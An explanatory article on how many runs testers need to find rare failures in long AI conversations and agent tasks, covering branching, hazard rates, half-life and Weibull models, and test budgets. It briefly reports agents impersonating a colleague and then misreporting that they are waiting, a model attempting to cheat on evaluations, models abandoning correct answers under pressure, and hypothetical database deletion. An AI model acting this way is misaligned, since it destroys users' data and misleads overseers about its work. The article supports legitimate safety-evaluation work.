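# How Many Runs Does It Take to Find Rare Failures in Long AI Conversations and Agent Tasks?

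## What is a trajectory, and why are there so many of them?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, works through a task by issuing commands to other software and reading the results. It may search a code base, edit a file, run the tests, read the errors and edit again, for dozens or hundreds of rounds. A long conversation with a chatbot works the same way, except that a person supplies the replies. People who deploy these systems want to know how often the systems will do something seriously harmful, such as deleting data without being asked. The obvious method is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works well for a failure that occurs once in fifty runs but becomes very expensive for one that occurs once in a million. Engineers who test buildings, aircraft and self-driving cars have faced the same problem and developed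 ways around it. How well their methods work for language models is partly an open question.

### The parts of a run

In a single run, the model writes something (a sentence, a command or a tool call), the environment returns a file listing, an error or a user's next message, and the model writes again. The full sequence is a *trajectory*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a chain x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on, where each a is an action, each o is what the agent then observes, and each x is the state of the agent and its environment at that moment. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can finish by writing that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so anyone counting failures has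 to check the database as well as the text.

A drive to work illustrates the other terms. A *step* is one unit of the run, such as the stretch of road from one junction to the next. For an agent, a step is usually one tool call, and in a chat it is usually one turn, but it can also be a single *token*, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at a time. The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next. On the drive, that means the car's position, the fuel in the tank and the traffic. For an agent, it means the text that the model receives as input (its context) and the condition of the files, accounts and services the agent can reach. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory up to a given step, such as the drive as far as the third set of lights.

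The *hazard* at a step is the probability of failing there, given no failure before it. For a driver who has reached the third set of lights without a puncture, the hazard is the chance of a puncture before the fourth. If nails are scattered evenly along the road, the hazard is the same on every stretch, whatever happened earlier, and the failure is *memoryless*. A *path-dependent* failure is possible, or much more likely, only after particular earlier states. Running out of petrol is path-dependent because it can't happen just after the driver fills the tank, but becomes likely once the driver has passed the last station with little fuel left.

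Agents have path-dependent failures too. Wang and colleagues describe one in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had an administrator's login to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting is usually sensible, but two earlier steps had made it useless here. How the hazard of real agents changes over a task has to be measured. Toby Ord had hypothesized that it stays constant, but he gives up that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

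The length of that run also depends on what is counted. It lasted 22 minutes, and its log holds 201 events, of which 98 are agent actions. Only two of those actions (the renaming and the misdirected message) changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. A hazard "per step" or a number of possible trajectories means little unless the unit is stated.

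### How the number grows

Suppose a run can continue in b distinct ways at every step, where b is called the *branching factor*. After one step there are b possible prefixes. Each can continue in b ways, so there are b × b prefixes after two steps and b^T trajectories after T steps.

With b = 3, ten steps give 59,049 trajectories, which a computer could list instantly. Fifty steps give about 7 × 10^23, which would take about 23 million years to check at a billion per second. Two hundred steps give about 2.7 × 10^95, far more than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Real runs branch less evenly, since some steps have only one sensible continuation and some runs stop early, but there are still too many trajectories to list.

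Three options per step is an assumption, and a low one if each step is a single token, because the model then chooses from its entire vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this allows about 10^47 different outputs of ten tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence.

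Nearly all of those are gibberish that the model would practically never produce. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) tried to measure how many continuations a model might plausibly produce. Its branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is the number of equally likely options that would be as uncertain as the model's actual, uneven distribution. In tests mainly on Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those last two values held for ten tokens, the raw model would have about 62 billion effective openings and the assistant about six.

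This offers limited reassurance about rare failures because the measure weights each continuation by its probability, so a harmful branch that a model takes once in a million runs adds almost nothing to it. The experiments also used a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens at each position, up to about a tenth of the total probability, and a rare failure may well begin with one of those tokens. In the same experiments, unexpected text in the context widened the branching again, and tool results could easily have that effect on an agent.

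Researchers who count whole tool calls get small numbers, though these too depend on what counts as a difference. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions each, ten times over, and found on average between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, even though a run lasted only four or five steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks such as scheduling a meeting, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. A comparison of tool names alone gave 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences per ten runs. The agents' final messages, however, matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The same ten runs can therefore contain two or three different trajectories, or nearly ten. (Ten runs can never show more than ten, so none of these figures says how many trajectories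 are possible.)

It is unclear which comparison a safety tester should use. Yagubyan found that variation in the arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, did not predict whether the agent got the task right. But a command that deletes a scratch folder and one that deletes a customer database can have the same tool name and differ only in the argument. *GraphACM* (2026) merges equivalent states to compare repeated runs. Merging shrinks the tree, but it is safe only to the extent that the merged states are alike in whatever leads to the failure.

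A tester can't reduce the tree to a single trajectory by switching off the model's randomness. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes a model always pick its most likely next token. But according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), agents still diverge from run to run because tools return varying results, and because rounding in the arithmetic and differences between machines can change the output even when the history is identical.

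### Why the count is not the test budget

With a figure like 10^95, testing is hopeless only if it means inspecting every trajectory, which takes work proportional to b^T. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes the same problem in structural engineering, where the question is whether a building or bridge fails under uncertain loads. An engineer who tries n values for each of d uncertain inputs has n^d combinations to check, and d is often around a thousand.

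*Plain sampling* avoids the trap. The tester runs the system from the start many times and uses the fraction of runs that fail as the estimate. Suppose two agents each fail once in a hundred runs, but one has a thousand possible trajectories and the other has 10^95. A thousand runs of either agent will produce ten failures on average, with the same scatter around ten, because each run is in effect a toss of the same weighted coin. Zuev shows that, in general, the accuracy of the estimate relative to the true probability depends only on that probability and the number of runs. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) points out that the shape of the failure region does not matter either, so the failing trajectories can resemble one another or have nothing in common.

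The argument holds only if the runs are independent. Mehta notes that they would not be if they shared a database that earlier runs had modified. The starting conditions and the replies the tester gives the agent must also match those in real use, because the fraction only measures failure under the conditions of the test.

The number of runs that plain sampling needs therefore depends on how rare the failure is, which has no fixed relation to the size of the tree. If all 2.7 × 10^95 trajectories of the 200-step tree were equally likely, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2.7 × 10^89 different failing trajectories, and a tester would need to hit only one of them to see a failure. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, an artificial task where exactly one sequence of L actions succeeds and there are no clues along the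 way. An agent choosing at random among A actions at each step hits that sequence with probability A^-L, so the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with length. The same is true of a failure that needs one exact sequence. With three equally likely options per step, a particular ten-step sequence comes up on average once in 59,049 runs, and a particular fifty-step sequence about once in 7.2 × 10^23, which is too rare to find by plain sampling.

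Most agent failures presumably lie between these extremes. A path-dependent failure requires certain steps, perhaps three or four, while the rest of the run can vary freely.

The size of the tree does matter when a tester tries to improve on plain sampling. The ideal guide would be the probability, at each prefix, that the run eventually fails from there. Yang, Mittal and colleagues explain that computing this exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is the enumeration problem again. Before the first token, it is the same failure probability the tester set out to find. Practical methods have to use an approximation or some other signal, and how much they improve on plain sampling depends on how good that signal is.

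### Finding, estimating and bounding

A developer may need only one failing trajectory to learn that a failure exists and start fixing it. Corso, Moss and colleagues call the search for such a trajectory falsification in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Because one genuine example is enough, the search can use hostile inputs or rigged tool results, but the example then doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues make the same point about red teaming, which means hunting for inputs that trigger bad behaviour. Falsification also tends to find one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

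With plain sampling, estimating how often a failure occurs requires observing it several times, because a single failure in a million runs is compatible with a true rate several times higher or lower. The estimate must also apply to the system as people will use it, so a tester who makes failures more common in order to observe some must correct for that change.

A company deciding whether to release an agent may only need to show that the failure is rarer than some agreed limit, without estimating its probability. Enough runs without a failure can show this. According to Corso and colleagues, testers deem a system safe either when its failure probability is below an acceptable threshold or when no failure has appeared after "adequate exploration" of the possibilities. The second ground is much harder to interpret when there are 10^95 possibilities and any test covers a tiny share of them.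 Finding a failure, estimating its probability and showing that it is rarer than a limit take different numbers of runs, and enough runs to find a failure can be far too few to estimate its probability.

### A running example

Suppose a software agent makes 200 tool calls per run, and each run costs 20 dollars. In one run in a million, the agent does something destructive, such as deleting a company's live database. These figures are hypothetical.

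A run of 200 calls is long but realistic. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses 2,518 agent trajectories, which average 28 steps on SWE-bench (repairing bugs in real software) and 33 on TerminalBench (tasks at a command line). The longest reaches 200 steps. Some runs are much longer, and Wang and colleagues mention a simulated vending business in which a run can exceed 20 million tokens.

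The price of ten cents per call is an assumption. Mehta's short question-answering runs cost between one and five cents each, or about a cent per step at most. Calls late in a long run tend to cost more because the model processes a longer context, and running the environment and checking the outcome also cost money. If a tester's runs are cheaper, every dollar figure falls in proportion.

The failure rate is per run, not per call. If customers start a million runs a day, one run a day will lose a database on average. A tester who repeats the run will see the failure once per million runs on average, at a cost of 20 million dollars per observed failure.

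The deletion might be a memoryless failure, in which every call has the same tiny chance of containing a wrong path. Or it might be possible only after the agent has obtained elevated permissions, or has mistaken the live database for a test copy some forty calls earlier. Both kinds of failure can have the same rate of one in a million, and plain sampling then needs the same number of runs to find either. A method that restarts runs from the middle can help much more with the second kind, because the tester can look first for the dangerous state and then for the deletion.

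## How quickly do small independent risks add up?

Suppose the deletion in the running example is memoryless, with the same small hazard h at every tool call. Multiplying h by the number of calls gives roughly the risk for a whole run when that risk is tiny. It can't be right in general, because a hazard of 1% over 200 calls would give a 200% chance of failure.

It is easier to start from the chance that nothing goes wrong. The agent gets through one call without a failure with probability 1 − h, two calls with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and T calls with probability (1 − h)^T. Every run has either no failures or at least one, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

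With a hazard of one in a thousand, this gives about 18% for a run of 200 calls and about 63% for 1,000 calls. Multiplying the hazard by the number of calls would give 20% and 100%. That product, hT, is the average number of failures per run if runs continued after each failure. Runs of 1,000 calls would then average one failure each, but some would have more than one, so about 37% would have none.

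For rare failures, the difference hardly matters. The product hT overstates the risk by a fraction of roughly hT/2, which is a tenth when hT is 0.2 and half a millionth when hT is one in a million. For larger totals, e^(−hT) is a convenient approximation of (1 − h)^T, the chance of no failure. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that the true chance is never higher than e^(−hT), because log(1 − h) is at most −h. The approximation therefore slightly understates the risk of failure.

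In the running example, one failure in a million runs, spread evenly over 200 calls per run, is a hazard of 5 × 10^-9 per call, or one failure in 200 million calls. If runs differ in length, the average length replaces 200. At ten cents per call, 200 million separate calls cost $20 million, the same as a million whole runs, so splitting runs into pieces saves no money when every piece is equally likely to fail.

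The formula also shows how much a developer gains by making single steps more reliable. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each step succeeds 99% of the time and the task needs all of them, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, this takes 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that gains in step accuracy that look negligible on a short test can let a model complete much longer tasks. For a harmful act, a run ten times as long needs one tenth the hazard per step to keep the total risk the same.

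### What independence adds

The derivation multiplied one factor of (1 − h) per step, which looks as if it requires the steps to be independent. It doesn't, provided each hazard is the right one. Let h_t be the hazard at step t, which already assumes no earlier failure. The chance of surviving two steps is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second given that the first went well. Continuing in this way for every later step gives

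P(no failure in T steps) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

for any process whatever. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the success rates of AI agents, arrives at the same kind of product and remarks that it is "just the chain rule" of probability.

Each h_t is an average over all the histories that have survived to step t, and the hazard after any one history can be far higher or lower. Suppose one run in a thousand obtains elevated permissions at call 100. Only those runs can delete the database, and in them each of the last 100 calls has a hazard of one in 100,000. A run with the permissions then has about a one in a thousand chance of deleting the database, so the rate over all runs is again about one in a million. The averaged hazard is zero for the first 100 calls and about 10^-8 for each of the last 100. Multiplying the 200 factors gives the right total,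 even though the failure depends heavily on what happened earlier.

Independence assumes only that a run's history does not change h_t. In the example, the hazard at call 150 would have to be the same for runs with and without the permissions. The hazard could still vary from step to step, for example if some stages of the job delete files and others only read them. A failure is memoryless only if it meets the independence assumption and its hazard is constant.

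The total is the same as with a constant hazard, so it can't show whether independence holds. But inside the dangerous state, the hazard per call is 2,000 times the constant value of 5 × 10^-9. A tester would have to look inside the runs to see this.

The product will be wrong if a tester uses the wrong rates. Suppose reviewers inspect calls picked at random from many complete logs and find a mistake in one call per thousand. That rate includes second and third mistakes in runs that had already gone wrong, so it isn't a hazard. With 200 calls per run, the share of runs containing a mistake could be as low as 0.1%, if every call in those runs is a mistake, or as high as 20%, if no run contains more than one. Assuming independence gives 18%, which is close to the worst case.

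Real agents sometimes do worse on longer tasks than independent compounding predicts, and sometimes better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 task attempts by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long. It completed 22.2%. But the average completion rate across all ten models rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, where compounding predicts a fall. The length classes presumably contain different tasks, so both results may partly reflect differences between the tasks other than length.

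### Ord's half-life

The clearest use of this arithmetic on agents is a model that Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted to data from the research organisation METR. Ord revised it in 2026, after a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) convinced him that the hazard falls as a task goes on. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such data can't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises. The 2025 version is still worth knowing as a baseline and for its simple rules of thumb.

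The data come from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a file to many hours of programming, and timed skilled people on most of them. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then estimated the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has an even chance of completing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the results Ord used, this was 59 minutes.

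Ord's model measures task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent that has survived so far has an even chance of getting through one more half-life, however much it has already done. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 90% chance of completing one day's work has an 81% chance of completing two days' work.

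The half-life also determines the horizon for any other success rate. If H is the half-life, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H). This equals a required rate p when t = H × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Prediction for a 59-minute half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322, about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds |
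| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

METR had measured only the first of these. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter, so the agents were less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives implied.

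The lower rows are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. At one failure in a million, the formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of five thousandths of a second of human work. No task is that short, and a curve fitted around 50% success is a poor guide to failures as rare as the one in the running example.

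*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) points out that dividing the hazard by some factor at every moment multiplies every horizon by the same factor, even if the hazard isn't constant. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204. Those rates are nearly identical, as one would expect if the hazard at every point in a task had halved roughly every seven months as newer models came out.

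A half-life describes an agent's average over a set of tasks, and its success rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks and never solved another third. If every task had the same half-life, it would have solved nearly all of them about half the time. A low average rate of harmful acts could likewise come from a few tasks on which an agent acts harmfully much more often.

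### Recoverable mistakes and harmful acts

The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the run, so it is inaccurate when an agent can recover. Agents often can, for example by trying again when a wrong path returns an error message. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives an extreme example. By the formula, a 50% chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about seven in ten million per step. The paper's method instead divides the task into very small steps and corrects errors along the way. The steps must be small enough that a correct answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely. For a task like this, the formula should use the rate of errors that remain after correction, which can be far lower than the rate at which the model makes them.

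Recovery matters less when the failure is itself a harmful act. Wang and colleagues contrast a malformed tool call, which an agent can correct, with an unauthorised disclosure of data, which is a safety failure whatever final answer the agent gives. Deleting a live database, the running example, is like the disclosure because the deletion has still happened even if the agent might later restore a backup. Counting runs with at least one failure therefore suits this example better than it suits task completion, although an agent may still notice and correct the mistakes that would have led to the deletion.

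METR's data, however, are about whether agents complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs by two OpenAI models and sorted all but two into poor planning, faulty reasoning, giving up too early, and repeating actions that had already failed. o1, the later model, gave up too early in half of its 32 failed runs. Giving up fails the task but usually harms no one. But an agent that deletes someone's files while completing the task can count as a success if the automatic scoring doesn't check those files.

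The result can also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement.

Ord's half-life therefore can't be used to set the hazard in the running example. It describes a different kind of failure, and it is measured in minutes of human work, which don't convert to a fixed number of tool calls. As models improve, one kind of failure may even become rarer while the other becomes more common, because an agent that gives up at call 20 can't delete a database at call 150.

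## Does the risk of failure stay the same as a run goes on?

Ord's half-life assumes a constant hazard. To check this, researchers have borrowed a more flexible formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machine parts last. In the *Weibull curve*, the probability of reaching time t without a failure is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how quickly runs fail overall, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with time. The hazard at time t is (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1). If k is 1, the last factor is always 1, so the hazard is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, as the risk of death does for children after infancy. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by about 24% if k is 0.6 and doubles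 if k is 2.

METR uses a different formula, the *log-logistic curve*, in which the success rate on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/H)^β). H is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls with task length. If we treat task length as elapsed time, this curve implies a hazard that falls when β is 1 or less, and one that rises and then falls when β is above 1.

### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's revision

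Hamilton (2026) fitted both curves to METR's results. The Weibull k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people doing the same tasks, it was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton tentatively suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI agents keep making random errors throughout.

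The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve each fit better for seven models, and a combined comparison slightly favoured the log-logistic. In a review of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried both curves on a harder test. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the agent's results on that family. The two curves had similar errors.

Ord nevertheless revised his model in February 2026, because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. Under the revised model, agents succeed more often than his half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. With k = 0.6, for example, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, where the half-life gives 25%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, it completes 84% instead of 93%. A falling hazard would also explain why METR's 80% horizons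 are shorter than the half-life predicts. On a Weibull curve, the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a k between about 0.63 and 0.82.

The two curves are nearly the same in the middle of the data but differ at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but says the data can't show which curve is right. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while its whole collection has about 230.

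Even the middle of the log-logistic curve depends on results from the shortest tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were better than the real ones. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises its predicted success rate on long tasks.

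### Longer tasks may simply be harder

A k below 1 in this data doesn't establish that the hazard falls during a run. METR records only whether each attempt passed or failed, not when it went wrong. Agents also usually work much faster than the people whose times define the length of a task. Hamilton's fit therefore compares tasks that take people an hour with different tasks that take people four hours. Using this comparison to learn about the fourth hour requires assuming that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and notes that METR's data can't test it, because no task appears at two lengths.

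Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation in which nothing accumulates over time. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. Suppose each subtask's difficulty is a random number, and a model is assigned m random numbers, with m larger for more capable models. The model succeeds if the highest number is one of its own. With n subtasks, each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the model succeeds with probability m/(m + n). If n is proportional to task length, this is METR's log-logistic curve with β equal to 1.

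Hilton checked that prediction against METR's fits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of 1.01, and the other language models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below 1, as expected if the estimated task lengths were noisy. Hilton's model describes how tasks differ in difficulty and doesn't include time elapsed within a run. If his curve were read as a survival curve anyway, the hazard would be 1/(H + t), which falls to half its starting value by the 50% horizon, H.

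Hilton accepts that agents also fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one, which his model leaves out. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face subtasks of varying difficulty one after another, which would combine the two explanations. The data are probably too noisy to fit such a model.

Even among tasks of the same length, the average hazard can fall as runs go on if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs of hard tasks, each with a constant hazard of 10% per step, and 1,000 runs of easy tasks, each with a constant 1%.

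| Step | Hard runs still going | Easy runs still going | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 11 | 349 | 904 | 3.5% |
| 21 | 122 | 818 | 2.2% |
| 51 | 5 | 605 | 1.1% |

The average hazard falls by four fifths because the hard runs fail early and drop out, so the average at step 51 comes almost entirely from easy runs. No individual run becomes safer, but a tester who saw only the last column might conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on.

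Demographers have long known this effect, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that it could account for all of Hamilton's result. Any Weibull curve with k at or below 1, and any log-logistic curve with β at or below 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. These curves could even come from tasks whose hazard rises, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In one simulation, where each task had a constant hazard but the hazard varied widely between tasks, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the best agents. The human value of 0.37 might have a similar explanation, since both the tasks and the people attempting them varied.

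If each run has a constant risk of failure but some runs are riskier than others, the average risk among runs that haven't failed yet can fall over time but can't rise. A rise during a run is therefore better evidence that the risk within runs really changes than a fall of the same size.

### What repeated attempts add

METR's data provide further evidence on whether the hazard is constant, because each agent attempted the same task several times. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard. Two independent attempts at a one-hour task expose the agent to two hours of risk, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance of completing one two-hour task with the same hazard. This also holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, later hours are safer, so a single task must last more than two hours to be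 as risky as the two one-hour attempts. If the hazard rises, the equally risky task is shorter than two hours.

Zhao used this comparison to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five frontier models in METR's first data release, but in the newer release they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. They did not clearly point to a falling hazard for any model. In a separate analysis that Zhao cites, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

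These results reflect how often attempts at the same task agree. In another of Zhao's analyses, 83% of the sets of attempts were unanimous, all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. A rising hazard could produce such agreement. Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI, and whether an agent passes may depend almost entirely on the task rather than on chance. Attempts launched together might also share a fault, such as a broken server. Zhao concludes that separating a rising hazard from badly measured difficulty would require observing the same task at several lengths. Until someone does this on METR's tasks, Ord's revision and the opposite conclusion both remain possible.

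### Studies that record when a failure happens

Researchers who record the turn at which a conversation fails can measure the hazard directly. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation began with one of 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. If the model answered correctly, a simulated user challenged the answer up to eight times with stock messages, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim to be an expert or a suggested wrong answer. The conversation failed at the first turn where the model abandoned its correct answer. If it had not failed by the end of the eighth turn, the analysis counted it only as having lasted that long, since it might have failed later.

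To measure drift, Li and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the distance between consecutive messages. A sudden jump raised the hazard. For GPT-4o, one extra unit of distance was associated with about 4.7 times the hazard. Cumulative drift, the sum of the distances so far, was associated with a lower hazard. In a second analysis, which predicts how long a conversation will last, greater cumulative drift was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to gradual change.

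The evidence for adaptation is weak. Conversations that survive longer have more messages over which distance adds up, which could make drift look protective in the second analysis even if it had no effect. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, against nearly eight or more for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. Because the user's messages came from fixed templates, moving from "Are you sure?" to an insult counts as drift even though the topic hasn't changed. The finding about sudden jumps may therefore be partly due to some challenges being more effective than others.

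Still, the failures were partly predictable. A monitor built from the drift measurements and other details raised an alarm before 76% of the 88 failures in a separate test set, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 conversations that did not fail. Some of this success may have come from information available before the first challenge, since the monitor's inputs also included the model's identity and the question's difficulty.

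Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, followed agents for longer on a much simpler task. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the agent had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models and varied the instructions. They told some agents to act as a child or an older person, and some to crave marshmallows. Some could see what other agents had chosen, and some had to question themselves before answering.

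Averaged over all conditions, 17.6% of runs ended early, and 6.2% ended at the very first step. Over the remaining 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. Part of this drop could be the mixture effect, because an agent playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of eating at any given step as one playing an adult. Without the personas, the early spike was smaller and the hazard was flatter.

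Models differed in how their risk of failure changed over a run. GPT-4o-mini's risk stayed low and nearly flat, apart from occasional late spikes with certain personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three steps. The risk for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked twice, at the start and in roughly the last six steps. These categories are loose, and the paper puts Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one place and with the early-spike models in another.

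The late peak is the most interesting of these patterns because a mixture of constant hazards can't produce one. But the agents knew how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so the peak may depend on the approaching end of the task instead of the number of steps already taken. If so, a ten-step version might have a late peak too. Eating an imaginary marshmallow is also very different from deleting a database, so there's no reason to expect the same model to have the same hazard shape for both.

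*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied more obviously unsafe behaviour and found that short tests can be misleading. It tested two small models that accept images as well as text, in conversations of up to ten turns. An automatic judge scored each reply, and a conversation failed at the first reply below a set safety score. On several test sets, fewer than half of the original models' conversations finished without a failure. Training on multi-turn conversations delayed failures or prevented them within the ten turns.

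The same study compared other training methods that used only single-turn examples. One version of the smaller model passed 73% of single-turn safety tests but only 27% of multi-turn ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the multi-turn test also required helpful answers and used a different scoring rule. Many of its conversations also began harmlessly and introduced the dangerous request later, so failures could rise because of the script even if the model was no more likely to fail on a given request. Either way, the result suggests that a single-turn test may not be enough.

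The step at which an agent failed can be difficult to identify. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which failures tended to begin early but show symptoms late. The failure rate for such runs would appear to spike early if a tester recorded the first wrong assumption, but rise late if the tester recorded the first visible damage.

### What the shape means for the test budget

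In the running example, stopping each run after 20 of its 200 calls would cut the price per run from $20 to $2. Whether this lowers the cost of finding a failure depends on how much of the risk falls in those 20 calls. Under a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, that share is about (20/200)^k for a failure as rare as one in a million runs.

| k | Share of failures in the first 20 calls | Cost per failure seen, stopping at 20 calls | Cost per failure seen, full runs |
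|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | $8 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 10% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | 1% | $200 million | $20 million |

An early spike in failures favours short runs, and a sharp one can favour them more than the first row suggests. In the marshmallow runs, about 35% of the failures came at the first of 20 steps, so a tester who stopped there would have seen about seven times as many failures per step as one who ran all 20.

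When the risk of failure rises late in a run, short runs waste effort and give misleading results. If the agent can delete the database only after call 150, no number of 150-call runs will uncover the problem. A tester who assumes a constant hazard and extrapolates from the first 20 calls will estimate zero risk for the whole run.

The tester doesn't know in advance how the risk changes over a run. Measuring this for a one-in-a-million failure would require seeing several such failures at different points, which takes more runs than most testers can afford. The pattern for a more common failure, such as giving up, is easier to measure but may be quite different. A tester who shortens most runs to save money therefore still needs some full-length runs, because only those can reveal a risk that appears near the end.

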